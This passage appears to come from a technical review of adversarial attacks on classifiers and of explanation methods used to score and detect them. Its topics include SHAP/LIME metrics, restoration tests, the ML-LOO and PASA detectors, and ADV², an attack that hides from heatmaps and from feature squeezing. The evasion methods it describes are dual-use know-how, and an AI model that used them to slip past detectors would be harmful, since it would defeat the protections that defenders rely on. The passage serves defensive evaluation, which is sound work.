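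Precision is harder to interpret with more than two classes. Suppose an attack makes a model classify a handwritten 9 as an 8, and 80% of the changed pixels point away from "9" and towards "8" but towards no other digit. Averaged over the nine wrong digits, the first term is only 0.09, so the precision is 0.44. The input falls below the threshold even though most of the changed pixels contributed to the misclassification. For attacks aimed at a particular class, Amich and Eshete avoid this problem by counting only the features that point towards that class.

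### Results for eight models

Amich and Eshete tested the metrics on three datasets. CuckooTrace, which they collected, describes 40,000 Windows programs by 1,549 yes-or-no features recorded while the programs ran. EMBER describes Windows programs by 2,351 features extracted without running them, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. On the malware data, the attack changed a program's features until the classifier labeled it benign. In CuckooTrace the attack could only add features, and in EMBER it had to keep values within their allowed ranges. On MNIST, it added random noise to the background. They used LIME to explain the malware classifiers and SHAP to explain the digit classifier.

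The last two columns come from a case study in which explanations of the clean inputs guided the choice of features to change.

| Model | Accuracy after attack | HCR | APE | Accuracy after guided attack | APE, guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, neural network | 6% | 35% | 33% | 0% | 14% |
| CuckooTrace, logistic regression | 22% | 35% | 39% | 0% | 6% |
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 19% | 36% | 61% | 0% | 51% |
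| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 8% | 67% | 38% | 1% | 3% |
| CuckooTrace, Extra Trees | 16% | 33% | 55% | 0% | 1% |
| EMBER, LightGBM | 56% | 95% | 7% | 27% | 3% |
| EMBER, neural network | 12% | 97% | 5% | 12% | 3% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 33% | 44% | 49% | 25% | 43% |

On average, 55% of the attacked inputs were highly correlated with their changes, and 36% of the changes pointed towards the true class. Amich and Eshete conclude that success rates can misrepresent how well an attack works at the level of individual features.

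The errors behind the averages range from 5% to 61%, and the causes of this variation are hard to separate. Amich and Eshete suggest that features extracted without running a program are more sensitive to attack, but the two malware datasets also allowed different kinds of change. On MNIST, the noise was added without regard to direction, so chance alone would produce an error of about 50%.

The random forest's 61% error is more likely a sign of an inefficient attack than of robustness at the level of single features, though the paper interprets it as robustness. The attack had already cut the forest's accuracy to 19%, and the guided attack cut it to zero.

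The table also shows that LightGBM, a tree ensemble, still classified 56% of its inputs correctly, so at most 44% fooled it. The HCR, as defined, can't exceed that share, but the reported HCR is 95%, so the published rates probably cover only successful attacks. A low HCR doesn't mean that most changes pointed the wrong way. The guided attack fooled Extra Trees, another tree ensemble, on every input, and the HCR was 48%. If none of the changed features had been neutral, the other 52% of inputs would each have had an error of at least 50%, and the average error across all inputs would have been at least 26%. The reported average is 1%, so most of the changed features in those 52% must have been neutral.

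Across the eight models, guiding the attack lowered the average accuracy from 21% to 8% and the average error from 36% to 16%. The fall in accuracy is the better evidence that the explanations contained real information about the models, because the fall in error results partly from using the same explanation methods to choose the features and score the result.

Some attacks failed despite high precision. Amich and Eshete attribute this partly to inaccurate explanations, and note that SHAP values for a single digit varied by about 1% over 100 runs. But the metric itself allows such cases, because it counts features but ignores how much each one contributes. If six changed features each contribute 0.1 to "benign" and three each contribute 1 to "malware", the precision is at least 0.6, even though the nine features together favour "malware" by 2.4.

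### A feature's value and the effect of changing it

The method can also misjudge whether changing a feature helped the attack, because an attribution measures what the feature's current value contributes relative to a baseline, not the effect of changing it from its original value. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to "malware" before an attack and 1 afterwards. The change lowered the malware score by 2 and so helped the attacker, but the method counts the feature as an error because it still points to "malware". Conversely, a feature whose contribution to "benign" falls from 3 to 1 hindered the attack, but the method counts it towards precision.

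The three-feature model shows how far this can go. The attack at ε = 0.2 is the best possible one for its budget, and all three changes lower the score. Here are the SHAP values after the attack for the two baselines used earlier:

| Feature | Effect of the change on the score | SHAP value, baseline 0 | Verdict | SHAP value, baseline 0.2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.4 | 0.2 | Error | −0.2 | Helped |
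| b | −0.2 | −0.3 | Helped | −0.1 | Helped |
| c | −0.1 | 0 | Neutral | −0.1 | Helped |

For the same attack and model, a baseline of zero gives a precision and an error of one third each, and the only change counted as an error is the one that did the most damage. A baseline of 0.2 gives a precision of 1 and an error of 0.

The problem is smaller where the baseline matches the original value. In CuckooTrace, the attack turned zeros into ones, and Amich and Eshete describe LIME as removing features by setting them to zero. A changed feature's attribution then estimates the effect of adding it. Logistic regression is also close to the linear model that LIME fits, so its 39% error probably means that many additions made the files look more malicious. Some of EMBER's features, such as its byte histograms, are usually above zero before the attack, so its low error rates are harder to interpret.

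*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) similarly uses attributions to study modulation classifiers, which identify how a radio signal carries its data. As the PGD budget rose from 0 to 0.1, Shapley values fell gradually and more of them turned negative. Under the precision metric, only values that had crossed zero would count as effects of the attack, and those that had fallen without crossing zero would count as errors.

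*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) uses feature ranks instead. The traffic feature "Number" stayed in first place under every attack, which the paper presents as a sign of strong robustness. However, a feature can stay first while losing most of its contribution, as long as the others remain below it. A feature that the attacker never touched can also move several places because the features ranked near it moved.

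The simplest correction is to use the clean input as the baseline. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, treat each changed pixel as a player in the Shapley calculation, and an absent player is a pixel with its original value. The attributions then divide up the change that the attack caused:

Σᵢ φᵢ = g(x′) − g(x)

Here g is the model's score, x is the clean input and x′ is the attacked input. For the three-feature model, this gives −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1, which are the true effects.

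### Restoring the original values

A more direct test needs no explanation method. The evaluator puts a changed feature back to its original value, leaves the other changes in place and runs the model again. If the correct label returns, the attack depended on that change. For the three-feature model, where the label is positive only above zero, all the combinations fit in a short table:

| Changes left in place | Score | Label |
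|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | −0.1 | Wrong |
| b and c | 0.3 | Correct |
| a and c | 0.1 | Correct |
| a and b | 0 | Wrong |
| a only | 0.2 | Correct |
| b only | 0.4 | Correct |
| c only | 0.5 | Correct |

Restoring either a or b corrects the prediction, but restoring c does not. The attacker therefore needed to change both a and b, and those two changes would have been enough without c. Restoring c still recovers 0.1 of the score, which the label alone doesn't show.

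Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, applied this test to photographs. They removed the perturbation from one 13-by-13-pixel region at a time and measured how far the true class's logit rose and the target class's logit fell. They classed a region's perturbation as mainly suppressing the true class if the rise was more than twice the fall, and as mainly promoting the target class if the fall was more than twice the rise.

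Across 5,000 attacked images, the regions with larger perturbations tended to have larger effects. The link was weaker for an iterated version of FGSM, which changes every pixel, than for attacks that concentrate their changes. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its importance under the L-infinity attacks that most robustness tests use. In this version of the test, Xu and colleagues replace negative effects with a small positive number, which hides any region where the perturbation worked against the attacker.

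With tabular data, restoring one feature on its own can create an impossible record, so the evaluator should restore features as a group when they depend on each other.

A restoration test also covers only the attack the evaluator ran, and another attack might succeed without changing the same features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a broader test, which looks for a set of features that rules out every adversarial example within the budget when those features are held at their original values. In the three-feature model at ε = 0.2, the attacker has to lower the score by at least 0.6. Holding feature a fixed limits the drop to 0.3, and holding feature b fixed limits it to 0.5, so either one is enough. Holding feature c fixed is not enough, because changing a and b can still lower the score by 0.6. This test requires a proof that no adversarial example exists,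 not just an attack that finds none.

### When changes work together

Restoring one feature at a time gives a clear answer in a linear model because each change has the same effect regardless of the others. In most models, the effects interact. Suppose an attack makes two changes that together raise the wrong class's score from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, both changes may be necessary, or either one may be enough.

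| | Both changes necessary | Either change enough |
|---|---|---|
| Score with one change | 0 | 1 |
| Score with both changes | 1 | 1 |
| Score lost by restoring one change | 1 | 0 |
| Score gained by making one change alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 |

Restoring the changed features one at a time makes each change seem responsible for the whole effect in the first model, so the two effects sum to twice the actual change. In the second model, neither change seems to matter. Shapley values always sum to the actual change, but they are identical in the two models, so a defender can't tell from them whether blocking one change would stop the attack.

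The interaction in the last row is the joint effect of the two changes minus the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues used interactions to group the changed pixels of an image into components that act together. These components didn't match recognisable parts of the picture. One covered a girl's neck and hair and areas with no particular meaning. An evaluator who restores only recognisable parts, such as a face or a background, may therefore split up changes that work as a unit. In ordinary networks, 56–69% of components lay mainly on the object, compared with 79–90% in adversarially trained ones.

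Testing every combination is rarely possible, since 20 changed features already allow about a million. The average interaction is much cheaper to compute. With v(S) for the wrong class's lead over the true class when only the changes in S are in place, Ω for all n changes and ∅ for none, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, proved that

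average interaction = (1/(n − 1)) × average over i of [v(Ω) − v(Ω without i) − v(i alone) + v(∅)]

This takes 2n + 2 runs of the model, or 42 for 20 features. A result far from zero suggests that restoring features one at a time will give misleading results, but a result near zero is less informative because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

An evaluator can use delta debugging, a technique from software engineering, to find a set of changes that is enough to fool the model. *AtPatch* (2026) describes it as a search for the smallest difference between a passing and a failing input that still causes the failure. Applied to an attacked input, the search undoes changes in large groups, keeps a group undone if the label is still wrong, and then tries smaller groups. It stops when undoing any one of the remaining changes would correct the prediction. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness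 via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) calls such a set 1-minimal.

A 1-minimal set need not be the smallest one. If change 1 alone fools the model, and changes 2 and 3 together also fool it, the search may discard change 1 early and stop at the other two. Repeating the search in a different order can reveal that change 1 is enough.

Poisoning adds another possible cause, because the model has changed as well as the input. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) shows how to divide the change in score between the two, using the outputs of both models on both inputs. In the earlier backdoor example, the trigger doesn't change the clean model's score, and the poisoned model gives the usual score without the trigger. Only the combination adds 5 to the score, so the Shapley calculation assigns 2.5 to the model and 2.5 to the input.

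### Comparing explanations with known changes in text

These ideas are easy to test on text because attacks often replace only a few words. *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues, 2023) compares LIME explanations of text classifiers before and after such attacks. In one example, replacing "offers" with "prescribes" and "rare" with "sparse" changed the classifier's prediction for a review from positive to negative, with 100% confidence both times. Two more runs, each with one original word put back, would show whether the attack needed both replacements.

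Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, measured whether explanations find the words behind an error. Their classifier takes a vote over 1,000 copies of a text, each with a random 80% of the words masked. They attacked it, deleted the 10% of words that each explanation method ranked highest, and counted how often the label changed. These are the results for the attack that replaces words:

| Dataset | LIME | Shapley values | EnsembleSHAP |
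|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 10% | 60% | 68% |
| IMDb film reviews | 28% | 85% | 98% |
| AG News articles | 20% | 85% | 91% |

EnsembleSHAP scores a word by how often the copies that contain it vote for the predicted label. The comparison favors it because Wang and Jia, to save time, computed LIME and Shapley values for the underlying single model and then tested them on the vote. Deletion is also a weaker test than restoration because it removes a word without putting the original back, so the label can change without becoming correct.

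An attacker can alter the ensemble's vote only through copies that contain a changed word, so a successful attack tends to raise the scores of the changed words. From this, Wang and Jia derive a guaranteed minimum number of changed words among the top-ranked ones. The guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more words, and it applies only to this kind of ensemble. It also doesn't establish that every changed word in the list was necessary for the attack.

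### Using SHAP values to judge attacks on tables

Itzhakev and colleagues instead use SHAP to judge how well an attacked record passes for a normal member of its new class. For each class and feature, they take the lowest and highest SHAP values among the unattacked training records as the normal range. They count a successful adversarial record as anomalous if at least one of its SHAP values lies outside the normal range for the class the model predicts. They take a low anomaly rate to indicate a high-quality attack.

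The table gives the rates for three attacks. The transfer attack chose its features by their SHAP importance in the attacker's own XGBoost model.

| Data and target model | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users, gradient boosting | 100% | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| Twitter users, XGBoost | 26.4% | 67.6% | 22.0% |
| Intensive care, gradient boosting | 29.0% | 19.4% | 3.5% |
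| Intensive care, random forest | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Video streams, gradient boosting | 5.3% | 9.4% | 90.3% |
| Video streams, LightGBM | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

No attack consistently produced the least anomalous records. On the video data, the SHAP test flagged 90.3% of the transfer attack's successful records against one tree ensemble and 0.6% against another. Itzhakev and colleagues also found that detectors based on SHAP values and on raw feature values can give different results. On the Twitter data, the feature-value detector mentioned earlier flagged every successful record from the boundary attack, but the SHAP test caught only 26.4% of those against XGBoost. On the video data, feature-value detectors missed almost all of the transfer attack's records against the first ensemble, where the SHAP test caught 90.3%.

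Some of the high rates may have little to do with the attacks. A new value from the same distribution has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the range of n earlier ones. The Twitter data contain 544 hateful users, about 400 of them in the training set, so each feature has about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. With 115 independent features, more than 40% of ordinary hateful users would be flagged as anomalous. Real SHAP values are correlated and often repeat, which lowers this figure, but the attack rates should still be compared with rates for unattacked records that were not used to set the ranges.

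Some rates are also based on very few records. Transfer attacks with randomly chosen features had an anomaly rate of 100% against the random forest on the Twitter data, but only about five of the 182 attacks (2.7%) succeeded.

Itzhakev and colleagues found that separate ranges for each class usually caught more attacks than one range for all classes. For HopSkipJump against the random forest on the video data, separate ranges caught 87.6% of attacks and the common range caught 0%. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a common range is at least as wide as the range for any single class and so can't flag a record that the separate range would pass. Yet the common range has the higher rate in several of their comparisons, such as 13.8% against 0% for the random transfer attack on the same model. This is impossible if both tests used the same SHAP values and the stated ranges, so the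 calculation needs checking before anyone relies on the size of the improvement.

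## Using explanations to detect attacked inputs

Measuring explanation drift requires the same input before and after an attack, but a deployed classifier receives only one version. An explanation-based detector therefore has to decide from that version's attributions alone whether an attacker has altered it.

Explanations cannot always distinguish attacked inputs from ordinary ones. The attack on the three-feature model at ε = 0.2 produces the input (0.1, 0.3, 0), with SHAP values of 0.2, −0.3 and 0. An unattacked input with the same feature values would have the same SHAP values. Detection can work only if attacked inputs differ systematically from ordinary ones, and attributions help only if they make that difference easier to find than the features or the model's scores do.

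### The spread of leave-one-out attributions

Leave-one-out is a simple attribution method. It sets one feature to zero, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, noticed that these values are usually more spread out for attacked images than for ordinary ones. The simplest version of their detector has three steps:

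1. Compute the leave-one-out value of every feature. For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 3,072 extra runs of the model.
2. Sort the values and take the interquartile range, which is the gap between the value a quarter of the way up the list and the value three quarters of the way up.
3. Flag the image if this gap exceeds a threshold.

An attack need not increase the spread. In the three-feature model, it reduces the gap between the largest and smallest attributions from 0.7 to 0.5. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks on deep networks move images into an unstable region near the decision boundary, where many pixels influence the prediction in different directions.

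The simple version misses attacks that make the model confident in the wrong label. ML-LOO therefore also measures the spread for neurons in the network's middle layers, and uses logistic regression to combine the results. The logistic regression needs examples of attacks to learn from, so Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean images and tested it on another 1,000 of each.

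The table shows how many attacked CIFAR-10 images the detector caught with the false alarm rate held at 5%. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that causes a wrong prediction, and lets the attacker set how confident that prediction should be. JSMA changes as few pixels as possible.

| Attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained only on C&W |
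|---|---|---|
| C&W | 98% | 98% |
| DeepFool | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary attack | 99% | 97% |
| JSMA | 82% | 91% |
| PGD | 98% | 48% |
| FGSM | 99% | 14% |

The detector transfers to unknown attacks that, like C&W, minimize the change to the input, but it transfers badly to PGD and FGSM, the two L-infinity attacks. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that it transfers to unknown attacks is therefore too broad.

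The choice of training examples matters even within one attack. When Yang and colleagues trained the detector on C&W images with a range of confidence levels, it caught only 21% of the lowest-confidence ones, compared with 98% of the C&W images in the first experiment at the same false alarm rate. A competing detector had identical results on both sets of images, so the attack was probably the same and the drop probably came from the new training set.

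The spread also depends on the explanation method. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tested the simple version with Integrated Gradients instead of leave-one-out. That version's average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST but 0.61 and 0.51 on two CIFAR-10 networks (guessing gives 0.5). This agrees with a review by several of the same researchers (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023). *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* found that the spread differed between clean and attacked images with plain gradients, but not significantly with Integrated Gradients.

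ML-LOO's high detection rates are now mainly of historical interest because they date from 2019 and every attack in the table targeted only the classifier.

### Masking the most important features

Another early detector tests how much a prediction depends on its top-ranked features. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) suggested that an attack works through a few features with unusually high attributions. They rank the pixels by Integrated Gradients, black out the top few and run the model again. If the label changes, they treat the image as attacked.

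Clean images whose labels change are false alarms, so the same experiment gives both rates.

| Images | Pixels masked | Attacked images whose label changed | Clean images whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top 20% | 53% (C&W) to 72% (FGSM) | 19% |
| ImageNet, small changes to many pixels | Top 0.4% | 71% (PGD) to 97% (C&W) | 33% |
| ImageNet, visible patches | Top 0.4% | 98.1% to 99.7% | 33% |

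Patches are the easiest attacks to detect. The attacker pastes a printed pattern into the picture, and most of the high attributions fall inside it. Jha and colleagues tested three patches on 1,000 images each. The banana patch fooled the classifier on 347 images, and masking changed the label on all but one. Smaller patches were easier to detect because the attributions were more concentrated.

However, a false alarm rate of 33% is far too high for most uses. Masking fewer pixels lowers it, but even masking the top 0.1% changed the label of 18% of clean ImageNet images. Clean inputs fail the test because masking detects heavy dependence on one feature, which is also common in predictions on clean inputs. In the three-feature model, the clean input gets most of its score from feature a, and setting a to zero lowers the score from 0.6 to exactly zero, which flips the label. For the attacked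 input, feature b contributes most to the negative label, and setting b to zero flips that label too.

Jha and colleagues check only the input with all the top pixels masked. They argue that if masking some of those pixels changes the label, masking all of them will too. This assumes that masking a given pixel pushes the score in the same direction regardless of which other pixels are masked, which may not hold for deep networks.

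### Comparing an input with a noisy copy of itself

PASA gets round the missing original by making its own second copy:

1. Add random noise of a fixed strength to the input.
2. Run the model on both versions and add up the absolute changes in the logits.
3. Compute Integrated Gradients for both versions and add up the absolute changes in the attributions.
4. Compare the two totals with thresholds set on clean inputs.

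PASA needs a nonlinear model. If noise adds 0.05 to each feature of the three-feature linear model, the score rises by 0.075 and the attributions change by 0.175 in total. Both changes are the same for the clean input and the attacked one, so PASA could not tell them apart.

Noise affects a deep network's response to attacked and clean images differently, but the direction of the difference depends on the dataset. The effect was larger for attacked images on MNIST, but larger for clean images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean photographs lie close to a decision boundary, while attacked ones lie far from any boundary, in regions without training data.

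Each test of PASA used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. These are the detection rates for two ResNet classifiers, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate. BIM is a version of PGD that starts from the original image instead of a random point.

| Attack | Budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 23% | 15% |
| FGSM | 64/255 | 100% | 84% |
| BIM | 8/255 | 11% | 16% |
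| BIM | 64/255 | 94% | 60% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 25% | 99% |
| PGD | 64/255 | 100% | 100% |
| C&W | 0.15 | 98% | 87% |

PASA's average AUC on the CIFAR-10 network was 0.93, the highest of the five detectors compared. But that average includes budgets up to 64/255, a quarter of the pixel range. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, PASA missed at least three quarters of the attacked images. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it covers every threshold, including those that produce far too many false alarms. For FGSM at 8/255, the AUC was 0.87, but PASA detected only 23% of attacked images at a 5% false alarm rate.

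BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, apart from the random start and the number of steps (10 for BIM and 40 for PGD), yet on ImageNet PASA caught 16% of one and 99% of the other. It may be responding more to how the attack ran than to the model being wrong. On MNIST, it caught only 3.4% of C&W images at the threshold meant to flag 5% of clean ones.

Anyone reproducing PASA needs to settle two details first. Bhusal and colleagues call the method unsupervised because its thresholds come from clean inputs, but they chose the noise strength based on how well it performed on attacked inputs. They also say in one place that PASA flags an input if either total fails its threshold, and in another that it does so only if both fail. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate and the two were independent, the first rule would give a false alarm rate of 9.75% and the second 0.25%.

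PASA also did well on network traffic, with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 for five attacks on an updated version of CIC-IDS2017. These attacks changed features freely, so they may have produced some records that could not occur in real traffic, and such records may be easier to detect than valid ones.

It is less clear how much the explanations contribute. Bhusal and colleagues show that in a single-layer network, the change in Integrated Gradients is proportional to the change in the output, so the attributions add little beyond the logits. When they tested each signal alone, the logits worked better than the attributions on one CIFAR-10 network, and on the other the attributions did almost as well as both signals together. ImageNet was the only dataset where the combination did much better than either signal alone.

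### Drift in recurrent intrusion detectors

Other detectors use the SHAP values themselves as a "signature" and look for patterns that distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones. Itzhakev and colleagues use a similar but simpler test, which checks for SHAP values outside the normal range. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) mentions SHAP signatures as a precedent, but its own detector uses explanation drift.

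An LSTM and a GRU were trained to sort network traffic into ten classes. Both are recurrent networks, which process records in sequence, but they differ in how they carry information from one record to the next. Each input was a window of five consecutive traffic flows. Both networks were 96% accurate on clean inputs, but FGSM with a budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU.

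Maseno and colleagues then computed SHAP values for each input before and after the attack. Their basic detector raises an alarm if the drift is large or if few of the top features stay the same. A second version feeds several measures of drift into logistic regression. On 100 inputs, the learned version had an AUC of 0.88 for the LSTM and 0.87 for the GRU, compared with 0.82 and 0.75 for the basic one. On 2,000 inputs, using a faster SHAP algorithm, the basic detector gave these results:

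| Network | AUC | Detection rate | Share of the other inputs left unflagged | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.70 | 72% | 85% | 73% |
| GRU | 0.73 | 71% | 86% | 82% |

Maseno and colleagues conclude that drift is a useful auxiliary signal but not enough on its own. Even this overstates drift's value for a detector in use, because the drift features require the clean version of each input. A defender who had that version could run the classifier on both and check whether the label had changed.

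The "other inputs" in the table were probably attacked too, but without a change in their predicted label. In the smaller test, Maseno and colleagues counted an input as adversarial only if the attack changed its predicted label. The published rates imply that they counted 37% of the LSTM's inputs and 47% of the GRU's as adversarial in the larger test, which matches the shares of labels that the attack changed. If so, the detector separates successful attacks from failed ones, and much of the difference in drift may come from the larger change in the model's output. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic remains unknown.

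### When attacks are rare

The tests of ML-LOO and PASA used equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs. In most applications, nearly all inputs are clean, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacked inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 100 out of 100,000 inputs are attacked, the detector catches 95 of them but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

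In general, with d for the detection rate, a for the false alarm rate and π for the share of inputs that are attacked:

share of alarms that are real = dπ / (dπ + a(1 − π))

The next table applies this formula to some of the published rates.

| Detector and attack | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms if half the inputs are attacked | Real alarms if one in 1,000 is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
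| The example above | 95% | 5% | 95% | 1.9% |
| ML-LOO, PGD on CIFAR-10 | 96% | 1% | 99% | 8.8% |
| PASA, PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | 25% | 5% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Masking, PGD on ImageNet | 71% | 33% | 68% | 0.2% |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% in the example would increase the share of real alarms only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Yang and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues report results for false alarm rates as low as 1%, but no lower. A test set of 1,000 clean images is too small to measure a rate of 0.1%, because only about one image would trigger a false alarm.

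Their false alarm rates may also be too low because both studies used only clean images that the model classified correctly. Bhusal and colleagues selected such images, and Yang and colleagues paired their attacked images with the originals. In use, a detector also receives unusual or ambiguous inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. The attributions for these inputs may well look abnormal and cause false alarms.

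Whether false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged inputs. A detector that sends 5% of images to a slower second model may be worth having even if few alarms are real, but one that blocks 5% of a company's legitimate email is not. An attacker may also try several versions of an input. If each version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 tries would give the attacker a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Blocking senders after their first alarm would stop this, but if only 2% of alarms were real, it would mostly block honest people.

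### Fooling the classifier and the explanation together

The attacks so far ignored the explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, asked what happens when the attacker takes it into account. Their attack, ADV², has two goals within an ordinary perturbation budget. The changed image should receive the wrong label that the attacker wants, and its heatmap should resemble one that the attacker has chosen, usually the heatmap of the clean image. The search minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

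total loss = error in the label + λ × distance from the chosen heatmap

Here λ sets how much the heatmap counts. The attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the explanation method.

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, two classifiers and four explanation methods. Two of the methods are the plain gradient and class activation maps (CAM), covered earlier. MASK searches for the smallest region that, when replaced with noise, makes the prediction collapse, and RTS trains a separate network to predict the important region directly.

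ADV² produced the chosen wrong label in 96–100% of cases, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD. With MASK, the heatmaps of the clean and attacked images had an overlap (intersection over union) of only 0.21 under ordinary PGD, so an analyst might well notice the attack. ADV² raised the overlap to 0.65 with MASK and from 0.29 to 0.93 with RTS. On a competition-winning skin lesion classifier, the overlap was above 0.62 for all four explanation methods.

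Zhang and colleagues also added a term to the attack's objective to evade feature squeezing, a detector that compares the prediction for an image with the prediction for a simplified copy. For one of the detector's settings, the detection rate fell from 99% to 17% for images designed to fool MASK and from 99% to 3% for those designed to fool RTS. The heatmaps stayed almost as close to the clean ones as they were without the added term.

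Zhang and colleagues argue that these results occur because predictions and explanations are partly independent. Each explanation method describes only one aspect of the model's behaviour, such as its gradient or the activity of one layer, so an attacker can keep that aspect unchanged and use others to change the label. To test this, they chose a wrong class at random and, separately, a random rectangle or circle as the target heatmap. If predictions determined explanations, these pairs should have been hard to produce, but ADV² succeeded in 99–100% of cases. For CAM, MASK and RTS, the heatmaps were much closer to the random shape than to the clean heatmap, though the plain gradient was harder to control.

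Zhang and colleagues note that, for Integrated Gradients, the drift that additivity requires limits this independence but may still leave an attacker plenty of room. This limit also applies to the distance from the clean image's heatmap, which a deployed detector can't measure. The attacker needs only a heatmap that looks normal for the new label, and any genuine image of that class provides an example.

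### Several explanation methods at once

If each method describes a different aspect of the model, a defender could use several. Zhang and colleagues tested how well an attack designed for one method carries over to the others. The table gives the average distance per pixel between the heatmaps of clean and attacked images, so a low number means the attack is well hidden.

| Explanation method | PGD, which ignores explanations | ADV² aimed at this method | ADV² aimed at one of the others |
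|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.13 to 0.74 |

An attack that is hard to detect with one explanation method is usually about as easy to detect with another as ordinary PGD is. In the most extreme case, images designed to fool MASK changed RTS heatmaps more than three times as much as PGD did. However, every attack aimed at another method was harder to detect with MASK than PGD was, so some of the concealment does carry over.

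These results apply to an attacker who knows about only one of the methods. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about all of them can add a term for each, as they did for feature squeezing, but they leave testing this to future work. They also note that explanation methods often disagree on clean images, so a defender can't treat every disagreement as a sign of attack. Two later detectors, X-ensemble and ExAD, learn from examples how several explanations look on clean and attacked images. According to Bhusal and colleagues, this makes them depend on having examples of the attacks they will face.

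Another defence is to retrain the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues trained RTS to give clearly different heatmaps for clean images and their ADV² versions, and reported that ADV² could no longer reproduce the clean heatmaps. Retraining is possible only for explanation methods that are themselves trained networks. It also makes the explanation method partly a detector, and it is often unclear how detectors handle attacks they were not trained on.

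### PASA against an informed attacker

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA against attackers who know how it works. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network with PGD at a budget of 0.1, adding terms that keep the attributions, the logits or both close to those of the clean image. Every version of the attack still fooled the classifier on all 1,000 images.

| Attack | PASA's AUC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
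| Ordinary PGD | 0.98 | 0.07 seconds |
| Also matches the logits | 0.76 | 0.3 seconds |
| Also matches the attributions | 0.75 | 26 seconds |
| Matches both | 0.69 | 28 seconds |

They say PASA's performance is still competitive because four other detectors had AUCs between 0.35 and 0.59 on the same images. They also stress that the combined attack is over 400 times slower than PGD, and that its heatmaps overlapped only partly with the clean ones (43% when the attack targeted the attributions alone). But a 28-second attack is still practical for an attacker who needs only one image to get through.

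An AUC of 0.69 is also worse than it may sound. If the suspicion scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 17% of attacked images while falsely flagging 5% of clean ones. If one input in 1,000 were attacked, about one alarm in 300 would be real.

A better attack might lower the AUC further, because PASA measures how much the logits and attributions change when noise is added, and neither of the added terms measures that change. The terms also make misclassification harder, because they keep the logits close to those of the clean image, which give the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on detectors avoids this problem by imitating an ordinary input from another class. The same approach might work on PASA, which has no access to the original image and so can't check whether the attributions have moved away from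 that image's attributions.

The difficulty of matching the clean heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the detector works. Bhusal and colleagues take the 43% overlap to mean that PASA still has a discrepancy to use. But an attacked image could have a heatmap quite unlike the original's and still respond to noise like a normal image.

### What a convincing test would measure

An informed attacker has to fool the classifier and pass the detector with the same input. Separate averages for the two can't show how often this happens, so the test should count joint successes. With s for the detector's suspicion score, τ for its threshold and 1[…] equal to 1 when the condition holds:

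joint success rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and s(x′ᵢ) ≤ τ]

The evaluator fixes the detection threshold τ on clean inputs before the attack. If an attack fools the classifier on every input and the detector catches 17% of them, the joint success rate is 83%.

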